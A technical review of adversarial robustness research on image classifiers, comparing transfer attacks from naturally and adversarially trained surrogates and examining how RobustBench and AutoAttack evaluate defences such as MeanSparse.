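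## How the match between surrogate and target changes transfer results

In a transfer attack, the surrogate and the target can each be naturally or adversarially trained, so there are four cases. Most benchmarks use only natural surrogates and therefore cover only two of these cases. Testing an adversarially trained target only with natural surrogates can make it look much safer than it is. Papers on transfer usually call adversarially trained models "robust", although these models vary widely in robustness.

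### Why matched pairs should transfer better

The linear classifier with one strong feature and 100 weak ones also shows how training could affect transfer. For an input of class +1, a score below zero is an error. When the input is unaltered, the natural version, which adds up all the features, scores 6, and the robust version, which uses only the strong feature, scores 1.

The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1.2, enough to fool either classifier using its own gradient. On a natural surrogate, every feature has the same weight, so the attacker spreads the budget evenly and lowers each feature by about 0.12. On a robust surrogate, the attacker spends the whole budget on the strong feature, which drops to −0.2. The scores become:

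| Surrogate | Natural target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered input) | 6 | 1 |
| Natural | −6.1 | 0.88 |
| Robust | 4.8 | −0.2 |

Of the four attacks, only the two whose surrogate matches the target succeed. The attack built on the natural surrogate fails against the robust target because it uses almost the whole budget to change features that the robust target doesn't use. The attack built on the robust surrogate fails against the natural target because it doesn't change the weak features that keep that target's score high.

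Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) point out in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that a naturally trained network can use both robust and fragile features. Adversarial examples made on a robust surrogate might therefore fool a naturally trained target by changing the features that both networks use.

*BlackboxBench* finds that attacks transfer better between models with the same training strategy, and attributes this to the models relying on the same spatial frequencies, meaning similarly coarse or fine detail. *RobustBlack* supports this pattern by comparing the gradients of surrogates and targets on 1,000 ImageNet images. The gradients of robust targets are closer in direction to those of robust surrogates than to those of natural ones, even when the architectures are very different. One exception is the MNIST challenge, where the public natural surrogate produced stronger attacks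 on the robust target than the public robust surrogate did.

### Natural surrogates against robust targets

*RobustBlack* compares a natural and a robust ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet images, using only natural surrogates. An attack succeeds if it changes the target's prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right.

The table shows four of the 13 attacks. MI-FGSM is the momentum attack that won the 2017 competition. LGV trains the surrogate for a few more epochs at a high learning rate, saves many copies along the way and attacks them together. BASES and TREMBA also query the target. BASES uses the target's outputs to adjust the weight of each surrogate in a group, and TREMBA uses them to search among the perturbations that a trained generator can produce.

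| Attack | Natural target, 4/255 | Robust target, 4/255 | Natural target, 16/255 | Robust target, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.8% | 1.5% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| LGV | 90.1% | 1.3% | 99.7% | 15.2% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 99.6% | 13.8% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 99.8% | 32.7% |

More computation made little difference. With four times the usual amount at 4/255, BASES succeeded on only 2.6% of images against the robust target, and TREMBA on 5.2%.

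One comparison that *RobustBlack* highlights, LGV's fall from 87.39% to 2.17%, needs some care. Both figures are for a budget of 4/255, but the first target is a natural ResNet-50 and the second is a robust ResNet-18, a smaller network. Comparing two ResNet-50s in the same table leads to the same conclusion, although another table in the paper gives 2.92% for the robust one.

The reported success rate of Square Attack, which uses only queries, falls from 79.04% to 16.06%. The 16.06% is for a budget of 4/255, but the text mentions a 79% success rate when describing tests at 16/255 with twice as many queries. The two figures may therefore come from different budgets, in which case the drop does not measure the effect of adversarial training.

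White-box AutoAttack succeeded against the robust target on 43.8% of images at 4/255, so the low transfer success rates don't mean that the target is nearly immune. The transfer attacks missed most of the harmful perturbations. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, succeeded on 16.06% of images, many more than the transfer attacks from these natural surrogates.

Transfer attacks from natural surrogates also do little to distinguish between robust targets. AutoAttack's success rate was 50.5% on a robust ResNet-18 and 42.9% on a robust WideResNet-50-2, a difference of 7.6 points. MI-FGSM's rates from a natural surrogate were 1.28% and 1.34%. These are too close to zero for a useful comparison, just as success rates on natural targets are often too close to 100%.

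### What a robust surrogate changes

*RobustBlack* then repeats the attacks at 4/255 with robust surrogates. For attacks that use one surrogate, it replaces a natural WideResNet-101-2 with a robust one. The table compares results on the natural ResNet-50 and on Swin-L, a large robust transformer. The GHOST attack randomly changes the surrogate's skip connections at every step.

| Attack | Natural target, natural surrogate | Natural target, robust surrogate | Robust Swin-L, natural surrogate | Robust Swin-L, robust surrogate |
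|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.6% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.9% |
| GHOST | 49.4% | 18.0% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| LGV | 87.4% | 81.3% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 17.9% | 1.3% | 12.6% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 67.5% | 1.3% | 4.4% |

Across the 11 attacks that use surrogates, robust surrogates lowered success on the natural target by an average of 35 percentage points. They raised success on four robust targets by about six points, which is a large proportional gain. GHOST, for example, fooled Swin-L about 15 times as often with them.

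The results for BASES and TREMBA are harder to interpret than those for attacks with a single surrogate, because the number of surrogates also changed. BASES had ten natural surrogates but only two robust ones. One of the robust surrogates was Swin-B, a smaller model from the same family and developers as Swin-L, and this similarity may have helped BASES reach the highest success rate on Swin-L.

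LGV is an apparent exception. The robust surrogate made little difference to it because LGV's extra training destroyed the surrogate's robustness. Ten of the resulting copies each had a robust accuracy of 0% under AutoAttack, while ten GHOST copies of the same network averaged 51.5%. LGV's results were therefore close to those of a natural surrogate. This supports the view that transfer depends on the surrogate's robustness when the attack runs, not on its architecture or how its training began. A benchmark should therefore measure a surrogate's robustness after any such preparation.

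### A target that is partly natural

One of the robust targets combines two networks, one adversarially trained and the other naturally trained. Such a combination is meant to keep the high clean accuracy of the natural network and the robustness of the other. It ranked second among the defended models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, but did badly against natural surrogates:

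| Target | AutoAttack | MI-FGSM, natural surrogate | BASES, natural surrogates | MI-FGSM, robust surrogate | BASES, robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L (rank 1) | 26.0% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| Combined model (rank 2) | 25.5% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 7.6% | 11.8% |
| Robust ResNet-18 (rank 21) | 50.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% |

With natural surrogates, both attacks fooled the combined model about twice as often as they fooled the much weaker ResNet-18. *RobustBlack* suggests that the combined model's natural component causes this, because a perturbation from a natural surrogate is likely to fool that component.

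An attack that fools only the natural network could still make the whole model wrong. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model averages the two networks' confidence scores. Under attack, the natural network gives 90% to a wrong class and 5% to the right one, while the robust network gives 60% to the right class and 10% to the wrong one. The averages are 50% for the wrong class and 32.5% for the right one, so the model errs even though the robust network was correct. If the robust network had given 97% to the right class and 1% to the wrong one, the model would have been right by 51% to 45.5%. The actual model combines the scores with a nonlinear rule designed to balance clean and robust accuracy, but it can still fail when its robust component has low confidence.

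The results with robust surrogates support this explanation. When the attacks used these surrogates, the combined model was harder to fool than Swin-L under eight of the 11 attacks. LGV was one of the three exceptions, succeeding on 4.9% of images against the combined model and 1.6% against Swin-L. This would be expected if LGV's surrogates had come to behave like naturally trained models. Running the attacks on each component separately would test the explanation more directly.

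The combined model's disadvantage against natural surrogates also depends on the perturbation budget. At 4/255, MI-FGSM fooled the combined model more often than the robust ResNet-18, but at 16/255 it fooled the combined model on 6.2% of images and the ResNet-18 on 12.4%. The combined model was still easier to fool at 16/255 than Swin-L, which MI-FGSM fooled on 3.4% of images.

### Robust surrogates ahead on both kinds of target

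Awad and colleagues covered all four cases and reached a different conclusion about natural targets. They used four small surrogate architectures and eight larger target architectures, each in a natural and a robust version, which gave 32 pairs for each case. The test set contained 2,000 ImageNet images, two from each class, and the attack budget was 16/255.

The robust versions came from "free" adversarial training, which is related to PGD training but takes less computation. It uses each gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation, and it repeats every batch, in this case four times. The perturbation budget during training was only 2/255.

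The attack was MIG, which combines momentum with integrated gradients. Instead of using the gradient at the image alone, it averages gradients along a path from a black image to the full image x:

IG(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · (1/s) · Σ ∂f(kx/s)/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, s

With s = 20, the attack uses 20 versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness. The result weights each pixel by its contribution to the prediction, and this weighting is meant to depend less on the surrogate's architecture.

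The average accuracy left on the targets was:

| Surrogate | Robust targets | Natural targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Natural | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Robust surrogates produced stronger attacks against both kinds of target, as shown by the targets' lower accuracy. Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can protect one model while giving attackers a better surrogate for others. To explain the effect, they mapped which pixels most influenced each network. A robust DenseNet-121 relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the naturally trained version relied more on feather texture and background. Different robust networks may therefore share features that correspond to parts of objects. The maps only illustrate this explanation and do not show that changing those features caused the transfer.

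The robust targets in this experiment were barely robust at the attack budget of 16/255. White-box 20-step PGD reduced every one of them to below 13% accuracy at only 5/255, so their accuracy at 16/255 must be even lower. But attacks transferred from natural surrogates left them with 48.09% accuracy. As in *RobustBlack*, the natural surrogates made the robust targets look much safer than they were.

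### Counting errors that came before the attack

Accuracy under attack combines two kinds of error: images that the attack changed and images that the target would have misclassified anyway. The difference matters when comparing natural and robust targets, because robust ones usually have lower clean accuracy. The share of correct answers that an attack removes is approximately

share lost = 1 − (accuracy under attack / clean accuracy)

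Two targets can have the same accuracy under attack even though the attack removed different shares of their correct answers. If an attack leaves 45% accuracy on a target with 60% clean accuracy, it has removed 15 of every 60 correct answers, or 25%. If it leaves 45% on a target with 80% clean accuracy, it has removed 35 of every 80, or about 44%.

Papers use at least three definitions of success. Suppose both of these targets see 100 images, and the attack corrects none of their existing errors. It does, however, move six of the first target's errors and three of the second's to a different wrong class. The success rates are:

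| Definition of success | Clean accuracy 60% | Clean accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong after the attack | 55% | 55% |
| The answer changes | 21% | 38% |
| A correct answer becomes wrong | 25% | 44% |

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* uses the first definition, which counts every error. *RobustBlack* and the transferability formula in *BlackboxBench* use the second. The third counts only errors on images the target had classified correctly. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks, that the evaluations they surveyed implicitly assume the third definition by considering only correctly labelled images.

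Awad and colleagues published each target's clean accuracy, so their results can be converted:

| Surrogate and target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust to robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 51.2 | 80% |
| Robust to natural | 78.3% | 26.6% | 51.7 | 66% |
| Natural to robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 16.2 | 25% |
| Natural to natural | 78.3% | 32.9% | 45.4 | 58% |

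The shares are minimum estimates because an attack may accidentally cause the target to classify correctly some images it had misclassified. Each of these images offsets one that the target classified correctly before the attack but not after it.

The conversion weakens one of the paper's comparisons. Attacks from robust surrogates lowered accuracy by about 51 points on both robust and natural targets. Robust targets ended with half the accuracy of natural targets, which makes them seem far more vulnerable, but much of that gap existed before the attack. Robust targets did lose a larger share of their correct answers, 80% compared with 66%.

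### Why the results differ on natural targets

In both experiments, robust surrogates worked better than natural ones against robust targets. Against natural targets, robust surrogates lowered the success rate by 35 points in *RobustBlack* but beat natural surrogates by about six points of accuracy in Awad and colleagues' experiment.

How errors were counted cannot explain the second result. Both kinds of surrogate attacked the same natural targets, so the targets' errors before the attack were the same for both. The conditional figures are still higher for the robust surrogates, at 66% compared with 58%.

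The choice of attack is also an unlikely explanation. All 11 attacks in *RobustBlack* did better on the natural target with natural surrogates, although MIG was not among them. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* tests MIG with a natural surrogate, and its performance does not seem unusual. Its average success rate is 47.9%, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM and 52.7% for a later momentum attack. But nobody has compared MIG with the other attacks on a robust surrogate, so the choice of attack could still have some effect.

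The strength of the surrogates' adversarial training is a better explanation. Awad and colleagues used slightly robust surrogates, which kept between 7% and 14% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 4/255. *RobustBlack* used a highly robust surrogate, whose GHOST copies kept about 52% accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test.

Springer and colleagues had already shown how much this matters. They took ResNet-50 surrogates that differed in their adversarial training budget, from 0 (natural training) to 5 in the ℓ2 norm. They then crafted images with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and tried to make other networks predict a particular wrong class. This is harder than causing any error. The success rates for some of their targets, all without adversarial training, were:

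| Target | Natural surrogate | Surrogate trained at 0.1 | Surrogate trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT, a transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with text | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A little adversarial training of the surrogate improved transfer to every target. More adversarial training improved it further on the two transformers, ViT and CLIP, but reduced it on the three convolutional networks. As the training budget rose beyond the best value, transfer to natural targets kept getting worse, while transfer to robust targets improved with the surrogate's robustness. The best budget also depended on the attack's loss. With cross-entropy, the success rate on VGG16 was 69.3% for the surrogate trained with a budget of 1 and 59.4% for the one trained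 with a budget of 0.1.

To test whether shared features were the reason, Springer and colleagues perturbed one image until its representation in the surrogate's last hidden layer was close to that of a second image. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two images' representations in the target's last hidden layer. With NASNetLarge as the target, the average over 9,900 pairs was 0.356 for the natural surrogate, 0.541 for the surrogate with a training budget of 0.1, and 0.271 for the one with a budget of 5. Slightly robust networks therefore seem to share many features with natural ones, while very robust networks seem not to use many of the features that natural networks use. The evidence is correlational, but the similarity and the attack's success peaked at about the same training budgets.

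This would explain both results on natural targets, but the other surrogates cannot be placed on this ℓ2 scale. An ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 3. But training at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 is not equivalent to training at an ℓ2 budget of 3, because the ℓ2 budget also allows much larger changes to a few values. The surrogates' accuracy under attack is a better guide to their relative robustness.

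The attack budget probably matters too because, as in the MNIST challenge, a robust surrogate may withstand the attack. At 4/255, the surrogate in *RobustBlack* withstood even white-box attacks on about half of the images. At 16/255, the weaker surrogates of Awad and colleagues would withstand them on very few. Neither experiment compared the two kinds of surrogate at the other's budget. That comparison would help separate the effects of the budget and the training.

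The architectures may also have contributed. The only natural target in the surrogate comparison of *RobustBlack* was a ResNet-50, and its single surrogate was a WideResNet-101-2, from the same family. In the results of Awad and colleagues, the robust surrogate was better in 27 of the 32 pairs with a natural target, but the natural one was better in all three pairs that they single out as members of the same family:

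| Surrogate and natural target | Accuracy left by the natural surrogate | Accuracy left by the robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 | 8.5% | 12.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7 | 14.4% | 22.9% |
| ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base | 33.9% | 39.5% |

Two naturally trained networks from the same family may share even their fragile features, which would remove the usual advantage of a slightly robust surrogate. The differences in these pairs are 3 to 9 points, so architecture alone is unlikely to explain the average 35-point gap in *RobustBlack*.

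### What the transfer benchmarks measure

The large transfer benchmarks were built mainly to rank attacks, and most of their models are naturally trained. The rankings in *BlackboxBench*, for example, mostly describe transfer from naturally trained surrogates to naturally trained targets.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, published in February 2026, uses more varied targets. It crafts images on a natural ResNet-50 at 16/255 and tests them on eight natural networks, including the surrogate, and five defences. Because the standard surrogate is natural, the results on the one adversarially trained target cover only the mismatched case. A low success rate there could mean that the target is robust, the surrogate is unsuitable, or both.

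The unconditional success rate makes this target's results even harder to interpret because it includes images that the network misclassifies without any attack. A basic multi-step attack without momentum scored 39.7% on this adversarially trained network and 17.7% on a natural Inception v3. MEF, one of the best attacks on natural targets, scored 47.6% and 91.4%, respectively. Clean errors probably account for most of the basic attack's 39.7%. If the adversarially trained network's clean error rate were 38%, for example, the conditional success rates would be about 3% for the basic attack and 15% for MEF, a fivefold difference that looks small in the unconditional rates.

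The ranking of attacks also changes with the target. An attack that randomly resizes and pads the image beat the translation-invariant attack of 2019 on all eight naturally trained networks. On one of them, the transformer Swin, it scored 45.3% and the translation-invariant attack scored 19.0%. But on DiffPure, a defence that uses a generative model to clean up images, the translation-invariant attack led by 32.3% to 19.9%. It also led on two of the other four defences, including the adversarially trained network, where the margin was only 0.3 points. Averaging over all 13 models hides these reversals and gives most of the weight to the eight naturally trained networks.

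The review by Suya and colleagues classifies attacks along four dimensions of what the attacker knows and can do: whether the attacker can query the target, how much detail the answers contain, how closely the attacker's data resembles the target's training data, and how much of that data the attacker has. The classification doesn't include how the target was trained, so two attacks can fall into the same category even if one was tested only on natural targets and the other only on robust ones. The review treats adversarial training of the surrogate as one of several ways to improve an attack.

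Suya and colleagues found papers that gave a new attack more knowledge or access than the older attacks they compared it with, and showed that an older attack could outperform the new one when given the same advantages. A better surrogate can also give a new attack an unfair advantage. In experiments by Springer and colleagues, an attack with cross-entropy loss on a natural surrogate made VGG16 predict the chosen class for 9.6% of images. Using a newer loss raised this to 40.0%, while keeping cross-entropy and using a slightly robust surrogate raised it to 59.4%.

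## How RobustBench ranks defended models

RobustBench runs the same attack on every model and ranks the models by their accuracy under that attack, whereas AttackBench and the transfer benchmarks keep a set of models fixed and rank attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The attacker has full white-box access, and the organisers run the attack themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures.

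### The four attacks in AutoAttack

RobustBench's standard test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from four attacks. They run in a fixed order, and each one sees only the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. APGD with cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps. It starts with a step of twice the budget and halves it when fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far. This removes a common cause of weak evaluations, a badly chosen step size.
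2. Targeted APGD repeats the search for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. It catches models whose extreme confidence makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish.
3. FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. Because it heads for the decision boundary instead of climbing a loss, it can break images on which both versions of APGD get stuck.
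4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries per image. It uses no gradients, so it can still work when they are misleading.

The loss in the second attack is a version of the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which fixes the weakness of the CW loss that Croce and Hein had pointed out:

DLR = −( z(y) − max z(i) ) / ( z(π₁) − z(π₃) ), with the maximum over all classes i other than y

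Here π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. Suppose the right class has a logit of 20 and two wrong classes have 5 and −10. The CW loss is −15 and the DLR loss is −15/30 = −0.5. If a developer multiplies every logit by 1,000, the model's answers and the DLR loss stay the same, but the CW loss becomes −15,000.

Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately on all the test images. The accuracy left on five CIFAR-10 models shows why they combined them:

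| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry) | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Modified training loss (Pang) | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian regularisation (Chan) | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| *k*-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
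| Bilateral adversarial training (Wang and Zhang) | 92.8% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |

On the PGD-trained network, the three gradient attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other. On the others, at least one attack fails badly. Targeted APGD was the most reliable across the 49 models in the main comparison, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack. APGD with cross-entropy was once 89 points behind. Combining attacks has a second benefit, shown in the last row, where FAB alone leaves 31.2% accuracy but the other attacks break some of the images it misses.

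Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

### Which models can enter

RobustBench restricts entry because a fixed attack gives misleading results on models it cannot handle. The first rule is that a model must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input. This excludes defences that round or otherwise quantise their inputs, like the MNIST network that set every pixel to 0 or 1. Attackers can get around the rounding with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real model forwards but replaces the rounding step with a smooth substitute to compute gradients. However, someone has to choose the substitute for each defence, and Croce and colleagues saw no way to standardise that choice.

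Under the second rule, a model must always give the same output for the same input. This excludes random resizing and padding, the runner-up in the 2017 competition. An attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, but this isn't always enough. Robust accuracy also needs a new definition when a model can classify the same image correctly once and wrongly the next time.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) measured how far randomness can mislead an evaluator. One of their CIFAR-10 models adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions. It kept 79.7% accuracy under NES, a query attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, but only 23.5% under a white-box multi-step attack that averaged the gradients.

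The third rule bans models that run an optimisation loop to make a prediction. PixelDefend, which cleans up each image in many small steps, is this kind of defence. Calculating gradients through such a loop takes a great deal of computation and often fails.

Croce and colleagues acknowledged that the rules bias the leaderboard, because a prohibited defence could still be a good one. They preferred reliable figures to accepting every defence, and said they would relax a rule if a reliable standard test for the excluded models appeared. They judged that the prohibited defences, unless they come with a proof, usually obstruct gradient attacks without adding much robustness.

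Developers must also publish a paper and share the model's weights, at least with the organisers. The leaderboard can temporarily list a result without weights, but marks it as unverified.

### The naturally trained floor

The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard of RobustBench has 99 entries, none newer than 2024. Its order depends on the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, which can be lower than AutoAttack's figure. A selection:

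| Rank | Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 7 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| 16 | WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE block | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
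| 79 | PGD training (Mądry) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 94 | *k*-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| 99 | Naturally trained WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The naturally trained network is last, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy is an upper bound, but here it is essentially exact because accuracy cannot fall below zero. This result confirms that AutoAttack works on an ordinary network and provides a baseline for the defences. ClusTR, a published defence, also has 0.00% robust accuracy, so it has no measurable advantage over natural training at this budget. Three other defences have robust accuracy below 1.4%.

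The naturally trained model's robust accuracy of 0.0% is weak evidence of how well AutoAttack works on defended models, since much weaker attacks also bring natural models close to zero. The score also does not show how fragile the natural model is, because a model that fails at 1/255 and one that withstands all perturbations up to 7/255 could both score 0.0% at 8/255.

The small network at rank 92 is evidence that AutoAttack can be accurate on a defended model. A proof shows that the network's robust accuracy is at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack's estimate is 32.64%, so AutoAttack can have missed harmful perturbations on at most 0.4% of images. But the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and none of the top-ranked models has such a proof.

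### How MeanSparse gained and lost the lead

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe the leading network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained it on 300 million synthetic images perturbed with ten-step PGD, and the training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, then added a small component to the finished network without retraining it. They measured the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature channel on the training images, and placed this operator before every activation function:

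output = μ, if |input − μ| ≤ α · σ
output = input, otherwise

If a channel has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and α = 0.25, the operator replaces every value between 0.9 and 1.1 with 1. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, so blocking them removes some of the attacker's influence with little loss of clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have put the modified network first.

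The operator also hides information from gradient attacks, as the threshold filters in the MNIST challenge networks did. Its gradient is zero at 1.05, even though a value of 1.12 would pass through unaltered and might help fool the network. BPDA can avoid this by, for example, computing gradients as if the operator passed every value through unchanged, while still using the real operator to make predictions.

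When an evaluator ran both versions of APGD with BPDA, accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%. MeanSparse had raised the fourth-place network's score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but with BPDA the modified version's accuracy also fell below the original's, to 68.94%.

These results leave no evidence of the improvement claimed for MeanSparse. They don't prove that it makes a network weaker, however, because the original and modified networks faced different attacks and every figure is an upper bound.

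How Amini and colleagues tuned the operator may have contributed. They searched for the threshold that gave the highest measured robustness while preserving clean accuracy. If the attack used in such a search cannot work around hidden gradients, the search will favor thresholds that hide gradients as well as thresholds that block harmful changes.

### Why adaptive attacks are still necessary

The problem extends beyond MeanSparse. AutoAttack's code is public, so developers can run it as often as they like and keep any change that raises the score. They may unintentionally fit their defence to AutoAttack's four attacks.

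Besides its entry rules, RobustBench guards against this by accepting evaluations from outsiders and ranking models by their accuracy under the best known attack. It also displays a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, because a drop that large suggests gradient masking.

Croce and colleagues introduced the warning because of the *k*-winners-take-all network. Square Attack had succeeded on many images where the other attacks failed, so they ran it from 30 random starts instead of one. The network's accuracy fell to 7.40%, from 18.50% under AutoAttack.

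The leaderboard also carries a warning about the neural ODE entry, a network whose last part computes its output by solving a differential equation. Its developers built it on an existing adversarially trained network. Adversarial images made by running APGD on that original network reduced the neural ODE entry's accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%.

MeanSparse, however, did not trigger the warning. Square Attack is usually much weaker than gradient attacks on adversarially trained networks. On the PGD-trained network in the first table, it left 53.1% accuracy, while targeted APGD left 44.3%. Square Attack can expose a complete failure of the gradient attacks but is unlikely to reveal a two-point error.

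An adaptive attack, designed for a specific defence, can find adversarial examples that a fixed attack misses. By 2020, almost every paper on a new defence included one, up from about a third in 2018, but many of these attacks were inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of each to well below what its developers had claimed, although nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks themselves.

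They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were generally simpler than those in the original papers. They spent most of their effort finding out what made each defence hard to attack. Some developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had attacked only part of the system, or had maximised a loss that could be high even when the model's answer was right, so the attack could fail even if it found the true maximum.

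No single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Two of the 13 illustrate the consequences for RobustBench. AutoAttack alone reduced the claimed robust accuracy of the modified training loss in the first table from 31.4% to zero. For *k*-winners-take-all, it reduced a claimed 52.4% to 18.50%, which was still at least 11 points too high.

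The 13 defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so they cannot be used to estimate the share of all defences that would fail. They also do not discredit adversarial training, which *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes as empirically robust, although it scales poorly to large models and does not carry over from one threat model to another.

### Is AutoAttack unrealistically strong?

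In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue that RobustBench's attack, AutoAttack at 8/255, is too strong to be realistic because it changes images so much that a simple detector would stop it.

Their detector applies a Fourier transform, which separates an image into coarse and fine patterns, and gives the strength of each pattern to a standard classifier. They attacked a naturally trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its images that the detector missed:

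| Attack | Success rate | Success rate after detection |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100% | 0% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 0% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% |
| CW | 100% | 42.7% |

The detector caught every AutoAttack image, but its published F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, implies that it also rejected about 8% of unaltered images.

Reducing the perturbation budget made AutoAttack harder to detect. Against a version of the detector that uses the network's internal features, the attack's success rate after detection rose from 0.3% at 8/255 to 15.1% at 2/255 and 18.8% at 1/255. At 1/255, however, AutoAttack fooled the network on only 56% of images even before detection.

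Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure, so this criticism of it misses the point. Any perturbation within the budget that fools a model shows that the model is not robust, even if the perturbation is conspicuous. The inconspicuous attacks fooled the same network just as often. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, DeepFool's median ℓ∞ distance on a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network was 0.003, about a tenth of the 8/255 budget. Perturbations this small also count against a model on RobustBench.

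AutoAttack is easy to spot on a natural target largely because APGD is designed to maximise the loss and uses the whole perturbation budget even when a tenth of it would be enough. On a PGD-trained network, Dong and colleagues' multi-step attack had a median distance of 0.030, so it needed nearly all of the budget for half the images. Lorenz and colleagues did not test adversarially trained targets, which are the models RobustBench ranks.

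Their attacks were also not designed to avoid the detector. A detector is part of the defence, so a white-box evaluation should let the attacker take it into account. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they tested in this way. Tramèr and colleagues describe an attack that works against many detectors by perturbing an image until its internal features resemble those of an ordinary image from another class.

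The criticism is more convincing as a warning about real systems. A detector could stop an attacker who doesn't know about it, and CIFAR-10 results may not apply to larger images. On ImageNet, the image-based detector missed 11.0% of AutoAttack images at 32 × 32 pixels but 0.7% at 128 × 128. Croce and colleagues themselves say that a good result on RobustBench does not guarantee safety in deployment.

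Bartoldson and colleagues raise a more serious problem with the 8/255 budget: some perturbations within it change what an image shows, while RobustBench assumes that none do. In a small study, they asked people to classify images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their leading network, and estimated that people would classify only about 90% of the full set correctly. The other images no longer fitted their original labels. For example, one altered horse did not look like a horse to the participants.

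If 10% of the images are invalid, the leader's 73.71% is about 16 points below a realistic maximum of 90%, rather than 26 points below 100%. The group's scaling laws, which predict robustness from the size of the network and its training data, also level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations with current methods.

The invalid images might also affect the ranking. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks produce perturbations that mislead people more easily. The strongest models may therefore be tested on the most images whose labels no longer fit, while a naturally trained network fails long before invalid labels matter.

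### Rankings at more than one budget

A ranking at a perturbation budget of 8/255 describes the models only at that budget, even if the images are valid and the attack is perfect. Dong and colleagues proposed instead reporting one curve of accuracy against the budget and another of accuracy against attack strength, measured in steps or queries.
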